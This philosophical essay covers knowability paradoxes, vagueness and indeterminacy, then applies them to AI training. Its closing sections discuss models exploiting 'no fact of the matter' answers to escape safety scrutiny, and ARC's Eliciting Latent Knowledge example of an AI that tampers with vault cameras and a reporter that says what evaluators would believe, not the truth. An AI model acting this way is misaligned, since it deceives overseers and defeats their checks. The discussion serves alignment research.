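Church questioned the rule on line 5. *Unknowable Truths* (Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri, 2024) quotes his remark that "it is an empirical fact that there are fools", and that a great enough fool might believe a conjunction without believing either half. Williamson added that a sensible person might be distracted, or die, before drawing the inference.

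Williamson also found a version of the proof that avoids the rule. It uses the statement "the number was odd, and nobody ever knows any conjunction that includes the claim that it was odd". Anyone who knew this statement would know such a conjunction, which would make the statement false. Nobody can know something false, so nobody can know the statement. This version needs only a truth that is not part of any conjunction that anyone knows, and the jar example seems to provide one.

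Goodsell and colleagues think that some theories of propositions cast doubt even on this, so they offer another argument. Let A be the proposition that everything that is actually true is true. A would have been false if anything had been different. For any number x, consider the proposition "either A, or nobody ever knows anything and the Sun's mass is exactly x kilograms". This is true because A is true, so by the knowability principle someone could know it. In any situation where someone knows it, somebody knows something, so the second alternative is false and A must be true. But A is true only if everything is as it actually is, so someone actually knows the proposition. The principle therefore implies that someone actually knows the corresponding proposition for every value of x, which is implausible because there are far too many values. Doubting line 5 therefore does little to help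 the anti-realist.

### The intuitionistic reply

Intuitionists accept the proof through line 10 but reject the step to line 11, because they do not infer Kp from the falsity of not-Kp. From the knowability principle they derive only "if p, then not not-Kp". Williamson pointed out in 1982 that this lets an anti-realist avoid saying that every truth is known. The anti-realist can even say that not all truths are known, since in intuitionistic logic this does not imply that there is a particular truth that nobody knows.

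Line 10 creates a further problem for the intuitionist. Suppose that nobody ever knows p. If p were true, it would be an unknown truth, which line 10 rules out, so not p. This means that if nobody ever knows that the number of coins was odd, it was not odd. By the same reasoning, if nobody ever knows that it was not odd, then it is not the case that it was not odd. These two conclusions contradict each other, so the intuitionist must deny that the question could stay unsettled for ever. Percival raised this problem in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anti-realist can again answer that not every question gets settled, while declining to accept that any particular question never does. This answer is consistent, but it is very hard to believe when the question is about a jar of coins that somebody has already spent.

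In *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, Artemov and Protopopescu (2016) defend a bolder response. Intuitionists equate truth with proof, and anyone who has a proof can check it and so come to know the proposition. "If A, then someone knows A" is therefore a truism. It sounds like a claim to omniscience only if we read "A" classically, as something that could be true without a proof. This is a good answer for mathematics, but it helps with the coins only if the truth that their number is odd also consists in somebody having verified it, which a realist denies.

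Dummett welcomed "if p, then not not-Kp" as the best statement of his view. In 2009 he proposed reading "not A" as the claim that we could never, even in principle, be entitled to assert A. Goodsell and colleagues reply with an example about rocks. Nobody can produce a rock that no one ever thinks of, because producing it would involve thinking of it. So on Dummett's reading, it is true that no rock goes unthought of for ever. But there are surely rocks deep underground that nobody will ever think of. The example is convincing, and it adds to the trouble Wright found with "not" in the case of Jones's bravery.

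### Tennant's restriction

Another response restricts the principle to exclude the statements that cause the trouble. Tennant (2002), in *Victor Vanquished*, calls a proposition Cartesian if we can suppose without contradiction that someone knows it, and holds that every Cartesian truth is knowable. "The number was odd" is Cartesian, but lines 4 to 6 show that "The number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was" is not. The restricted principle therefore doesn't apply to the second statement, and Fitch's proof cannot get past line 2.

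Dummett had suggested a narrower restriction in 2001, under which only grammatically simple statements have to be knowable if true. Tennant objects that this excludes many complex statements that can be known. It also removes the anti-realist's main reason for reforming logic. Anyone can check the simplest statements of arithmetic, such as sums, by calculation, so a classical mathematician can agree that all simple arithmetical truths are knowable and still apply excluded middle to the complex ones.

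Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig complained in 1999 that Tennant had given no reason for the Cartesian restriction except the wish to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often restrict a principle this way when they clarify a concept. Nunley reports in *A Critique of Cartesian Knowability* that critics including Williamson also charge that the restriction makes anti-realism trivial. Whether it does seems to depend on what "possible" means. If it means only "free of contradiction", the principle amounts to the claim that knowable truths are knowable. If it means that someone really could have found out, the principle is a substantial claim. For example, we can suppose without contradiction that somebody knows whether the number of dinosaurs was odd, but a realist can still doubt that anyone could have counted them.

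Williamson (2000), in *Tennant on knowable truth*, argued that a more elaborate proof also defeats the restricted principle. Suppose a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Let n be the number of books on Williamson's desk. Consider the statement "there is a fragment there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, n is even". Logicians count an "if" statement of this kind as true when its first part is false, so the whole conjunction is true. It also seems consistent to suppose that somebody knows the conjunction, so by Tennant's principle somebody could. But anyone who knew it would know about the fragment, and then n would be even. It is therefore possible that n is even. Since a given number cannot be odd in one situation and even in another, n is even. The same argument with "odd" shows that n is also odd, which is a contradiction.

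Tennant answered that one of the two conjunctions always fails the test. If n is 13, knowing the first conjunction would imply that 13 is even, which contradicts arithmetic, so that conjunction is not Cartesian. He defended this reply in *Williamson's Woes* (2010). The reply works if the test for consistency includes the truths of arithmetic, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude them.

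Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno raised a harder problem in 2002. Suppose the anti-realist also holds that whatever someone could know is true, and that whenever someone knows p, someone knows that they know it. If p is true and nobody ever knows it, the restricted principle implies that Kp is possible, so it is possible that someone knows Kp. Whatever someone could know is true, so Kp is true, which contradicts the assumption that nobody ever knows p. The argument applies the restricted principle only to p and Kp, which are both Cartesian. Tennant could deny that people who know something always know that they know it, but Brogaard and Salerno have other versions that rely instead on assumptions about possibility.

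### Edgington's knowledge from another situation

Dorothy Edgington was struck by how ordinary Fitch's unknowable truths are. One example is that there was a fly on the ceiling and no one noticed it. In 1985 she proposed instead the principle that if p is true in the actual situation, then there is a possible situation in which someone knows that p is true in the actual one. The knower does not have to be in the actual situation.

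If the owner had counted the coins, the owner could have known that "if nobody had counted, the number would still have been odd, and nobody would have known". The owner would then know that the troublesome conjunction holds in the situation where nobody counted, while being in a situation where it is false, so there is no contradiction. Schlöder (2019), in *Counterfactual knowability revisited*, discusses Edgington's example of a disintegrating comet that a probe has one chance to analyse. The probe fails, and nobody ever learns what the comet was made of. If the probe had worked, scientists would have known the comet's composition, and also that it would have been the same if the probe had failed.

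It is hard to see how the owner who counts can think about our situation in particular. When that owner says "the actual situation", the phrase refers to the situation with the counting in it. A description could pick out ours, but if it includes the fact that the number was odd, the owner knows only the trivial truth that the number was odd in a situation where it was odd. Williamson pressed this objection in 1987. In a second paper that year, *On knowledge of the unknowable*, he set it aside and argued that Edgington's treatment of her example doesn't extend to every case she needs. Edgington replied in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth* (2010) that non-trivial knowledge is possible. According to Schlöder, her idea was that the two situations share a history up to some event, such as the probe's landing, and a person can refer to the other way that event might have gone. Schlöder thinks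 this fails to single out one situation when the event has more than two possible outcomes.

Schlöder's repair includes the investigation in the definition of knowability. A truth p is knowable if someone knows it, or if there is an inquiry that nobody successfully carries out but that would have shown, if somebody had, that p would be true without the inquiry. For the jar, the inquiry is counting the coins. The repair also handles some measurements that destroy what they measure. If opening a sealed container of hydrogen lets the gas escape, a person can hold a flame to the escaping gas and learn what the container would have held had it stayed shut.

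This definition works only if undoing the inquiry in thought leads back to our own situation. *Concepts of Knowability* (Heylen and Morales Carbonell, 2023) describes an example of Williamson's in which it does not. A pebble lay at a certain place long before there was any intelligent life. Someone could have known this at the time only if the history of the universe had been very different. If such a knower asks what would have happened had nobody found the pebble, the closest alternative is one in which the same early creatures didn't pass that way, so the knower learns about that alternative and not about our world. Heylen and Morales Carbonell suggest admitting only inquiries that actual people could have carried out. This protects the definition but makes the pebble's position unknowable, so a defender of the principle must deny that it is a truth. Schlöder claims only that the principle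 is coherent, and does not believe that all truths are knowable in this sense.

### Which truths the proof reaches

Fitch's proof refutes the unrestricted knowability principle for anyone who uses classical logic and grants that there is a truth nobody ever knows. If a verification-transcendent truth is one that nobody could establish, then such truths exist. This is a gain for the realist, but these truths are unknowable because of their logical form, which combines a statement with the claim that nobody ever knows it.

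The statement that Socrates sneezed does not have this form. If he did sneeze and nobody ever knows it, the proof shows only that the conjunction "Socrates sneezed, and nobody ever knows that he did" is unknowable. A jailer in the cell could have heard the sneeze, so it satisfies the principle, which requires only that someone could have known at some time. We can't settle now whether he sneezed because the evidence is gone, but Fitch's proof does not concern lost evidence. An anti-realist can accept such conjunctions as exceptions to the principle and still hold that the truth about the sneeze depends on what somebody could have established.

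The number of dinosaurs is a better candidate for a truth that nobody could ever have known. No actual person could have counted them, just as no actual person could have found the pebble. Goodsell and colleagues suggest a more general class of examples. Suppose that no thinker ever rises above a certain level of intelligence. There are probably very detailed truths about how fundamental physical properties are arranged that imply this limit and that only a thinker above it could know. If so, nobody could know them, even though they are truths about the physical world and do not mention knowledge. This argument depends on a plausible claim about what minds can understand, whereas Fitch's needs only logic and two rules about knowledge.

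## How to tell an unknown answer from no answer

If the number of dinosaurs was definite, there is a fact about whether it was odd, even if nobody knows it. Other questions can't be answered because they have no determinate answer. *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003) defines an indeterminate question as one that is unsettled metaphysically and not merely epistemically, meaning that the facts themselves, and not just our evidence, leave it open. For example, the distribution of water droplets in the sky seems to settle that there are some clouds, but not how many.

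Critics sometimes accuse people of verificationism for saying that a question has no answer. Verificationism is the doctrine that a statement has no factual content if nobody can verify it. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, replies that being unverifiable and being nonfactual are different, and that the difference has been crucial to science. Lorentz and Einstein, for example, agreed that no experiment could show whether two sufficiently distant events happened at the same moment in an absolute sense. Lorentz thought there was a fact about this anyway, while Einstein thought there was not, because which distant events count as simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Their disagreement could still matter to physics, since John Bell later suggested reviving Lorentz's theory to make better sense of quantum mechanics.

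Some questions seem factual even though physics prevents anyone from ever answering them. Field's example is what is happening deep inside a particular black hole. Tidal forces would destroy any explorer long before they could look. If the laws of nature are partly random, nobody outside could predict the details either.

### Words that fit two things equally well

Before Newton, physicists did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight. People used "heavier than" almost entirely for things at the Earth's surface, where the object with more mass also weighs more. A 30-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10-kilogram rock on Earth but only about half the weight, because gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong. Field argues that there is no determinate fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense, because people's usage favoured neither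 mass nor weight. If one rock had both more mass and more weight, it would determinately be the heavier one.

Our own words may also be indeterminate. According to Field, Einstein in effect discovered that "more massive than" is indeterminate, because it could stand for either having more rest mass or having more momentum per unit of velocity.

Field takes another example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A community of English speakers loses contact with the rest of us and develops the theory of complex numbers independently. We call the two square roots of −1 "i" and "−i", and they call them "slash" and "backslash". Is slash the same number as i? We can tell 1 from −1 by how they behave, since 1 is its own square and −1 is not. But if we swap i and −i everywhere in mathematics, every true sentence stays true. So nothing in that community's mathematics could favour translating "slash"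 as "i" rather than "−i", and Field concludes that there is no hidden right translation. The community's theorems come out true on either one.

### Williamson's argument that every question has an answer

An argument by Timothy Williamson would rule out all of these verdicts. In Field's version, Joe's income, savings and debts make him borderline rich.

1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, then it is a determinate fact that he is rich.
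3. If Joe is not rich, then it is a determinate fact that he is not rich.
4. So it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich, or it is a determinate fact that he is not.

The argument doesn't depend on money, since the same steps would show that there is a fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream, or about which square root of −1 is slash.

Williamson accepts the conclusion, as does Roy Sorensen. Their view, epistemicism, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate, so some exact level of wealth divides the rich from everyone else. This keeps ordinary logic intact, but Field finds it "beyond belief" because it treats whether Joe is rich like a fact about the inside of a black hole. Some epistemicists reply that finding out about the black hole is only physically impossible, while finding out about Joe is conceptually impossible. Field answers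 that if there is a hidden fact about whether Joe is rich, our failure to detect it is a limitation of our faculties, and only someone who thinks there is nothing to detect can call it a conceptual matter. Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, adds that if "red" stood for a sharply bounded property, we would not know which property it was, or even whether it was something physical or a region of the colour wheel, and so we would hardly understand our own word.

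A more popular response accepts step 1 and rejects steps 2 and 3. Suppose the admissible ways of making "rich" precise put the threshold anywhere from £1 million to £3 million, and Joe has £2 million. He is rich on some of these readings and not on others. "Joe is rich or Joe is not rich" is true on all of them, so excluded middle still holds. Supervaluationists say a statement is determinately true if and only if it is true on every admissible reading, so neither "Joe is rich" nor "Joe is not rich" is determinately true. Field objects that this explanation is circular, because to say which readings are admissible, we have to exclude the ones that are determinately wrong, and determinacy is what we wanted to explain.

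If Joe is either rich or not rich, it is puzzling that wondering which should be pointless. Gaskin (2021), in *Future Contingency and Classical Indeterminism*, calls this the Field–Williamson argument, since Field came to share Williamson's doubts and gave up classical logic for such cases. Gaskin defends a supervaluationist view that keeps both bivalence and excluded middle. On this view, "Joe is rich" is determinately either true or false, but it is neither determinately true nor determinately false. Asking which is reasonable only when one answer is determinate. There is no further condition of being true but not determinately true that God could see and we could not. This reply is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who already feel they understand "determinately".

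We could instead reject step 1, the claim that Joe is either rich or not rich. According to Field, this can mean two things, and both have problems. If we deny the claim, we contradict ourselves, just as we would by denying that Socrates either sneezed or did not, unless we change logic drastically. If we only decline to assert it, we avoid the contradiction but fail to say that Joe's case is borderline. People could conclude only that we do not know whether the question has a determinate answer. To say that the case is borderline, we would need the word "determinately" again. The advantage of rejecting step 1 is that we do not have to explain why it is pointless to wonder which of two possibilities holds after agreeing that one of them does.

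### The two-thirds-full glass

*Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) describes someone who can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If a friend who can't see the glass asks, "Is it at least 65 per cent full?", the right answer is "I don't know." If the friend instead asks, "Is it pretty full?", "I don't know" would be misleading, because it suggests that the speaker can't see the glass very well. "Yes" and "no" would also be misleading, since either would make the friend less confident of the truth, that the glass is about two-thirds full. It is better to say "sort of" or "it's around two-thirds full". Dorr concludes that our reluctance to answer borderline questions has nothing to do with ignorance.

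Dorr keeps excluded middle, so the glass is either pretty full or not. We don't like to say this because it invites the question "Which?", and we have no straightforward reply. Dorr holds that when it is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full, it is also indeterminate whether the speaker knows that it is. Nearly everyone who has written about vagueness assumes instead that no human being knows it in such a case. Together with excluded middle, that assumption implies that the glass is either pretty full or not and that nobody can ever find out which. Dorr finds this as incredible as epistemicism.

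This is an odd claim about knowledge, and many philosophers will think they plainly do *not* know whether a borderline glass is pretty full. The observation about "I don't know" is much easier to accept than the theory, and it gives us a quick test. If someone with all the relevant measurements would still mislead people by saying "I don't know", the question is probably borderline.

### Credences that add up to less than 1

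Field wanted to explain, without presupposing the notion of "determinately", what it is to regard a question as having no answer. His proposal uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. In ordinary probability theory, a person's credences in p and in not-p add up to 1. Someone waiting for a fair coin to land has a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in not-heads. Someone who is sure that there was a definite number of dinosaurs, but has no idea whether it was odd, could reasonably divide their credence the same way.

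According to Field, this changes when a person suspects that the question is indeterminate. Suppose that Sam is secretive about money. A colleague gives a probability of 0.2 to Sam's being determinately rich, 0.1 to Sam's being determinately not rich, and 0.7 to Sam's being a borderline case. Field sets a person's credence in a statement equal to the probability that it is determinately true:

credence in p = probability that determinately p

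The colleague therefore has a credence of 0.2 that Sam is rich and 0.1 that Sam is not rich. These add up to 0.3 rather than 1 because the colleague gave the other 0.7 to Sam being a borderline case. The credence in "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich" is still 1, because that statement is a truth of logic. If the colleague became certain that Sam was a clear case, the two credences would add up to 1. In the square root example, Field gives a credence of 0 to "slash is i" and 0 to "backslash is i", but 1 to "one of them is i".

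The difference would show in what people do. The usual axioms of set theory leave open how large the infinite set of real numbers is, and mathematicians can consistently add any of a vast number of answers. A mathematician whose credences in an answer and in its negation add up to 1 may look for evidence about which is right. Field thinks our concept of a set is not precise enough to settle the matter, so he would say that looking for evidence is misguided and that each possibility is worth developing.

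In *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Dietz objects that it isn't clear what these numbers measure. Many philosophers understand a person's credence in a statement as the price that person considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. The colleague should then be willing to sell a bet on "Sam is rich" for 0.2 and a bet on "Sam is not rich" for 0.1. The colleague would collect 0.3 but have to pay out 1 whichever statement is true, and so would be certain to lose 0.7.

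Field could answer that a bet makes sense only if someone will eventually establish the correct answer. But nobody will ever settle a bet on whether Socrates sneezed, and Field wants us to have ordinary credences about that. To treat this question differently from one with no answer, he would have to say that it has a correct answer and the other doesn't. As Dietz points out, that relies on the distinction the credences were supposed to explain. This is the most serious objection to sorting questions by people's credences.

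Dietz also shows that a person's credences in p and in not-p do not fix their credence that p is indeterminate. In his example, someone has credence 0 in each of two statements and in their negations, yet is certain that the first statement is indeterminate and has no confidence that the second is. This can happen when it is unclear whether a case is even borderline. A stronger logic of "determinately" would rule the example out, but it would also imply that it is never indeterminate whether a case is borderline, which Dietz and Field both find implausible. Dietz grants that the two credences do fix the person's confidence that there is a determinate answer. A shortfall of 0.7 therefore means that the colleague has little confidence that there is an answer about Sam, which is weaker than being confident that there is none.

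Even a shortfall from 1 may not mean that the question has no answer. Suppose someone will say only that the probability of life on other planets in our galaxy is between 0.1 and 0.6. The lowest probabilities they accept are then 0.1 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which add up to 0.5, although the question plainly has an answer. Field replies that these lowest figures follow different mathematical laws from his credences and leave out part of what the person believes. He is right, but an observer who saw only the two numbers could not tell whether they were credences of Field's kind or lowest figures.

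Dorr doubts that vagueness requires any change in the theory of belief. Two explorers might hoot when they find a tree with a lot of fruit and yelp when they find one with less, with no sharp boundary between the two. Their two-word language is vague, but they could still count the fruit exactly, reason perfectly and have credences that obey the ordinary laws of probability.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of inclination

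Disagreement provides another kind of evidence. Wright distinguishes disputes of inclination from disputes of fact. Disputes of inclination include arguments about whether snails are delicious, whether cockroaches are disgusting and whether marital infidelity is all right provided nobody gets hurt. Disputes of fact include arguments about whether Scotland has any of the snails that people eat in France, whether cockroaches live entirely on decaying matter and whether an affair can sometimes help a marriage. Disputes of fact can be very hard to resolve, but we would not expect to reach a point where both sides should agree to differ and neither had made a mistake. We might well reach that point in an argument about whether snails are delicious.

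Wright explains the contrast by comparing opinions with photographs. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, something must have gone wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. Likewise, in a dispute of fact, we know in advance that a conflict of opinion involves some shortcoming, such as missing evidence, prejudice or faulty reasoning. He allows exceptions when the claim is vague or when people differ in how much evidence they require.

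Wright shows that we contradict ourselves if we say that neither side is mistaken in a dispute of inclination. Suppose that Ann thinks snails are delicious, Ben thinks they are not, and neither is mistaken. If snails are delicious, Ben is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition, so they are not delicious. But then Ann is mistaken, which also contradicts it. The argument uses very little logic, all of which intuitionists accept.

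One way out is to say that Ann means "delicious to me" and Ben means "not delicious to me". Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree, and Wright thinks that ordinary speakers hear a real disagreement. His own solution is to say only that we have no reason to think either of them is mistaken, not that neither is. In classical logic, the short argument above would prove that one of them is mistaken, but an intuitionist can accept that "neither is mistaken" is false without drawing that conclusion.

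Wright calls the situation a quandary. A statement presents a quandary for a person who

- does not know whether it is true,
- does not know any way of finding out,
- does not know that there is a way of finding out, and
- does not know that it is even possible to find out.

The person must also not know that finding out is *impossible*, so a quandary can end when someone learns more. In 2001 Wright gave the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved or refuted it at the time.

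Wright thinks the last condition holds even for a patch of colour between red and orange. We cannot say that nobody could possibly find out whether it is red, though many people would say so. Colours are there to be seen, so if a patch in plain view is red, someone could find that out, and the same is true if it is not red. If nobody could find out either way, the patch would be neither red nor not red, which is a contradiction. For the same reason he objects to saying that there is "no fact of the matter". We have no reason either to believe or to deny that there is a fact.

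His argument applies only to subjects where the truth cannot be hidden from everyone. It is plausible for colours and tastes but fails for the inside of a black hole, where we already think there are hidden facts. Where it applies, it replaces the label "no answer" with the weaker "no reason to think there is an answer".

### Jones's bravery

Dummett's example of Jones, who died without ever meeting danger, is hard to place on either of Wright's lists. Dummett took the question of whether Jones was brave to be about how he would have acted in danger. Everything anyone could have observed of his life may fit either answer. Someone who insists that Jones must have been either brave or not brave must then suppose that some hidden feature of his character settled the matter, which Dummett thought hardly anyone would believe on reflection.

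This seems too quick, because the hidden feature need not be mysterious. Jones had a nervous system, and its state on a given day may have fixed whether he would have run from a burning house or gone back in for a neighbour. If so, the question of what he would have done has an answer, even though we can no longer find it out. But "danger" covers more than fires. If Jones would have faced the flames but run from an angry crowd, we would still have to decide whether to call him brave. Dummett's question therefore combines an unknown fact about how Jones would have behaved with a decision about how to use a word.

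Some questions about what would have happened seem to have no answer. One that Field mentions is whether Bizet and Verdi would have been French rather than Italian if they had been compatriots. Nothing about the two composers seems to favour one way of making them compatriots over the other, so more biographical research would not help.

### Four working tests

None of these theories has won general agreement, but together they suggest some checks that people can apply without first choosing a theory.

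**Would a complete description of the underlying facts settle it?** A full record of the night in Socrates' cell would show whether he sneezed. But as *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* observes, studying heaps will never reveal the minimum number of grains in a heap, and no survey will show exactly where the Sahara begins. This test is the most useful of the four because it doesn't depend on whether anyone could obtain the description.

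This test has two weaknesses. First, people who disagree about whether a question is factual may also disagree about which facts are underlying. Lorentz would have included absolute simultaneity in the complete description and Einstein would have left it out, so the test only reproduces their dispute. Second, the word "settle" is unclear. An epistemicist will say that Joe's bank statements settle whether he is rich, although nobody could work out the answer from them. We could rule this out by requiring that a competent person be able to work out the answer, but then we would wrongly dismiss questions whose answers follow from the facts by reasoning too long for anyone to complete.

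**Is there a describable position from which someone could have found out?** A jailer in the cell could have heard Socrates, so that question passes. Anti-realists will like this test best, because it is close to Dummett's later criterion of truth about the past. Realists will accept a pass as good evidence that there is a fact, but they won't treat a failure as evidence that there isn't one. The question about the inside of the black hole fails, and so do Fitch's conjunctions, such as "the number of coins was odd and nobody ever knows it", which are as surely true as anything is.

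The test can also pass questions that may have no answer. Anyone can taste a snail and seem to discover that it is delicious, though there may be no fact about whether it is. Similarly, we could find out whether there is a sea battle tomorrow by waiting a day, but on Gaskin's reading, the ancient commentators Ammonius and Boethius held that a statement about such a battle is not yet definitely true or definitely false. Gaskin thinks the Field–Williamson argument succeeds against this view of the future, but not against the similar view of vagueness.

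**Could the disagreement survive without an error on either side?** Given Wright's argument, we should ask more carefully whether we have any reason to think that one side must have made an error. With snails we do not. The test goes wrong when evidence is scarce. Two careful historians may study the same few documents and disagree about whether a letter was forged because one of them needs more evidence than the other. One of them is wrong, though neither has reasoned badly. We should therefore imagine that the disputants have all the evidence that ever existed, not just what survives. Even then, a realist about taste or morals will reject the test and say that one side is failing to see something.

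**Would a choice of wording decide it?** If we replace "heavier" with "more massive" or "weighs more", the question about the two rocks has a straightforward answer. The same happens when we replace "pretty full" with "at least 65 per cent full" and measure the glass. But we can "decide" any question by changing what its words mean. If we redefined "odd" to cover every number, the number of dinosaurs would be odd. So the choice must be one that existing usage leaves open. Even then, an epistemicist will say that we have replaced the old question, which had an answer all along. Wright would make a similar complaint about replacing "delicious" with "delicious to me".

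It makes sense to apply the wording test first, because many questions contain both a choice of words and an unknown fact, and the other tests don't mean much until we separate the two. The table classifies eight questions this way.

| Question | What the tests suggest | Classification | Who would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening deep inside a particular black hole? | A complete description would include it, although nobody could be in a position to look | Unknown answer | Anti-realists who hold that someone must be able to find out |
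| Were two distant events absolutely simultaneous? | If Einstein was right, a complete description has nothing to say about it | No answer | Followers of Lorentz |
| Was the 30-kilogram rock on the Moon heavier than the 10-kilogram rock on Earth, in the sense used before Newton? | We know the relevant facts, and choosing mass or weight decides it | No answer | Epistemicists |
| How large is the set of real numbers? | The usual axioms leave it open, and people disagree about whether our concept of a set does too | Disputed | Field says no answer; those who think the concept precise say unknown |
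| Are snails delicious? | Two diners could know everything about snails and still disagree | No answer | Realists about taste; Wright would say only that we have no reason to expect an answer |
| Was the number of dinosaurs odd? | Usage leaves open which animals count; once we decide, the total is odd or even | Mixed: a choice of wording, then an unknown answer | Anti-realists, about the second part |
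| Was Jones brave? | How he would have acted in one specified danger may be a fact; whether such conduct makes a person brave is partly a choice | Mixed: possibly an unknown answer, then a choice of wording | Dummett, about the first part |
| Is the next AI system safe enough to deploy? | Whether it is covertly pursuing a hidden objective is largely factual; how much risk to accept is not | Mixed: an unknown answer, then a dispute of inclination | Moral realists, about the second part |

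### What a wrong label costs in training

If developers use labels like these to decide which answers to reward, and they mark an unknown answer as "no answer", they reward the model for saying that there is nothing to find out. The model then has little reason to look for evidence or to report the weak evidence it has. It can also say "there is no fact of the matter" with little risk, because an evaluator who cannot check the answer can rarely show that this reply is wrong. This could be dangerous in a safety assessment, where reviewers who cannot follow the evidence might accept that "scheming" is a matter of interpretation and stop asking whether its stated probability is too low.

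The opposite mistake is to treat a question that has no answer as though its answer were merely unknown. If evaluators must label "The glass is pretty full" right or wrong for a glass that is two-thirds full, their labels will record how they happen to use the phrase. The model will learn that usage and present it as information about the glass. If they must label whether infidelity is acceptable, the model will learn their moral opinions and present those as information. In both cases the model becomes an evaluation simulator, because the labels reflect only the evaluators' habits and opinions.

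Rewarding "I don't know" does not solve this problem. As Dorr's example shows, that reply suggests more information would help, so a user might pay for measurements that cannot settle the question. Asking for a probability has a similar drawback if the model's figures for "yes" and "no" must add up to 1. A figure of 0.5 could then mean either that the model has no evidence about a definite fact or that it classifies the question as borderline. Field's credences would distinguish these cases, but developers who adopted them would need to answer Dietz's objection about bets.

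A single label for a question that mixes facts and values gets at least one part wrong. If developers treat "Is the next system safe enough to deploy?" as a question of values, a model's poor estimate of the danger can pass as a preference. If they treat it as purely factual, somebody's tolerance for risk becomes part of the finding, and the decision-makers may not notice. Asking about the danger and the acceptable risk separately takes little extra effort.

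Marking a factual question as having no answer seems the worse error when a wrong answer could do serious harm, because people stop looking for the mistake. Treating a question that has no answer as factual often just wastes effort, though on moral and political questions it presents the evaluators' preferences as fact. Developers who can't tell which kind of question they have can reward the model for describing the underlying facts as precisely as its evidence allows. For example, "It's about two-thirds full" is a good answer whether or not there is a hidden fact about what counts as "pretty full", and an epistemicist, Field and Wright could all mark it correct.

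## How a fact outside the reward can be the aim of training

Someone has to judge a model's descriptions in order to reward it for describing the facts as precisely as its evidence allows, and the judge may know less than the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. In their example, the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault.

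### The diamond in the vault

The vault is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, and leaves that to an AI. The AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which of the predicted videos look good, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos people would judge to look good.

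Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. One sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The video looks as good as it would if the diamond were safe, so the search does not penalize the plan.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but a clever enough plan might fool them all. They also dislike an arrangement in which the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather use information that the predictor already has. To predict what a doctored camera will show, it must take account of the doctoring, so something in its internal state probably differs between the safe case and the theft. (It is less clear that the predictor must keep track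 of the diamond once the picture no longer depends on it. But an owner who learned that the camera was unreliable would already know enough to reject the plan.)

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. They can train it only where people are confident of the right answer, such as in cases where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans nobody can follow.

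### Two reporters with the same score

Two different reporters could perform perfectly in this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human judges each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The *direct translator* uses the predictor's variables to find the diamond, then sets the human variable to match. The *human simulator* is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

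The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") compares the human simulator and the direct translator on two cases. In the first, the diamond stays on its pedestal, and in the second, a robber hacks the camera and takes it. The videos are identical, so the human simulator answers "yes, it is there" both times, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second.

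As with the weather reporter, the fact can affect the reward only through the evidence that reaches the evaluator. If V is that evidence and D is the reporter's answer, the reward is some function r(D, V). Here V is the same whether the diamond is safe or gone, so each answer gets the same reward in both cases. No such function can favour "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when it is gone.

Leaving such pairs out of the training data doesn't help much. If the developers use only cases that people judge correctly, the two reporters score the same, like the two models trained on the engineer's labels. If a few human mistakes remain in the data, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

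*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a reporter that acts as a human simulator may simply have learned to work out answers for itself, much as people do, without any objective of looking good to them. It fails on hard cases because it doesn't use the predictor's better information. Developers therefore need to give the reporter the right structure as well as the right objective.

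Christiano and colleagues ask only that the model not give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. If a robber fools the predictor too, the direct translator's answer will be honest but false. But the owner cares about the predictor's internal state only as a source of information about the diamond, and prefers the direct translator because the predictor has more information than the people watching the video.

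### Why the fact can be the target

The argument for judging the training scheme by the fact has four premises.

1. The question has a determinate answer.
2. An answer that the evaluator approves can be false.
3. The difference matters to people who rely on the report.
4. Anyone who calls the evaluator mistaken is already appealing to a standard beyond the evaluator's verdict.

Developers may therefore adopt that standard as their target, whether or not they can compute it.

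The first premise excludes many questions. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it is much clearer whether it came from a strawberry plant, and that is often the question that matters. People can also argue about whether a chair is "the same" after someone has replaced it piece by piece, but saying that nothing happened to it would be plainly wrong.

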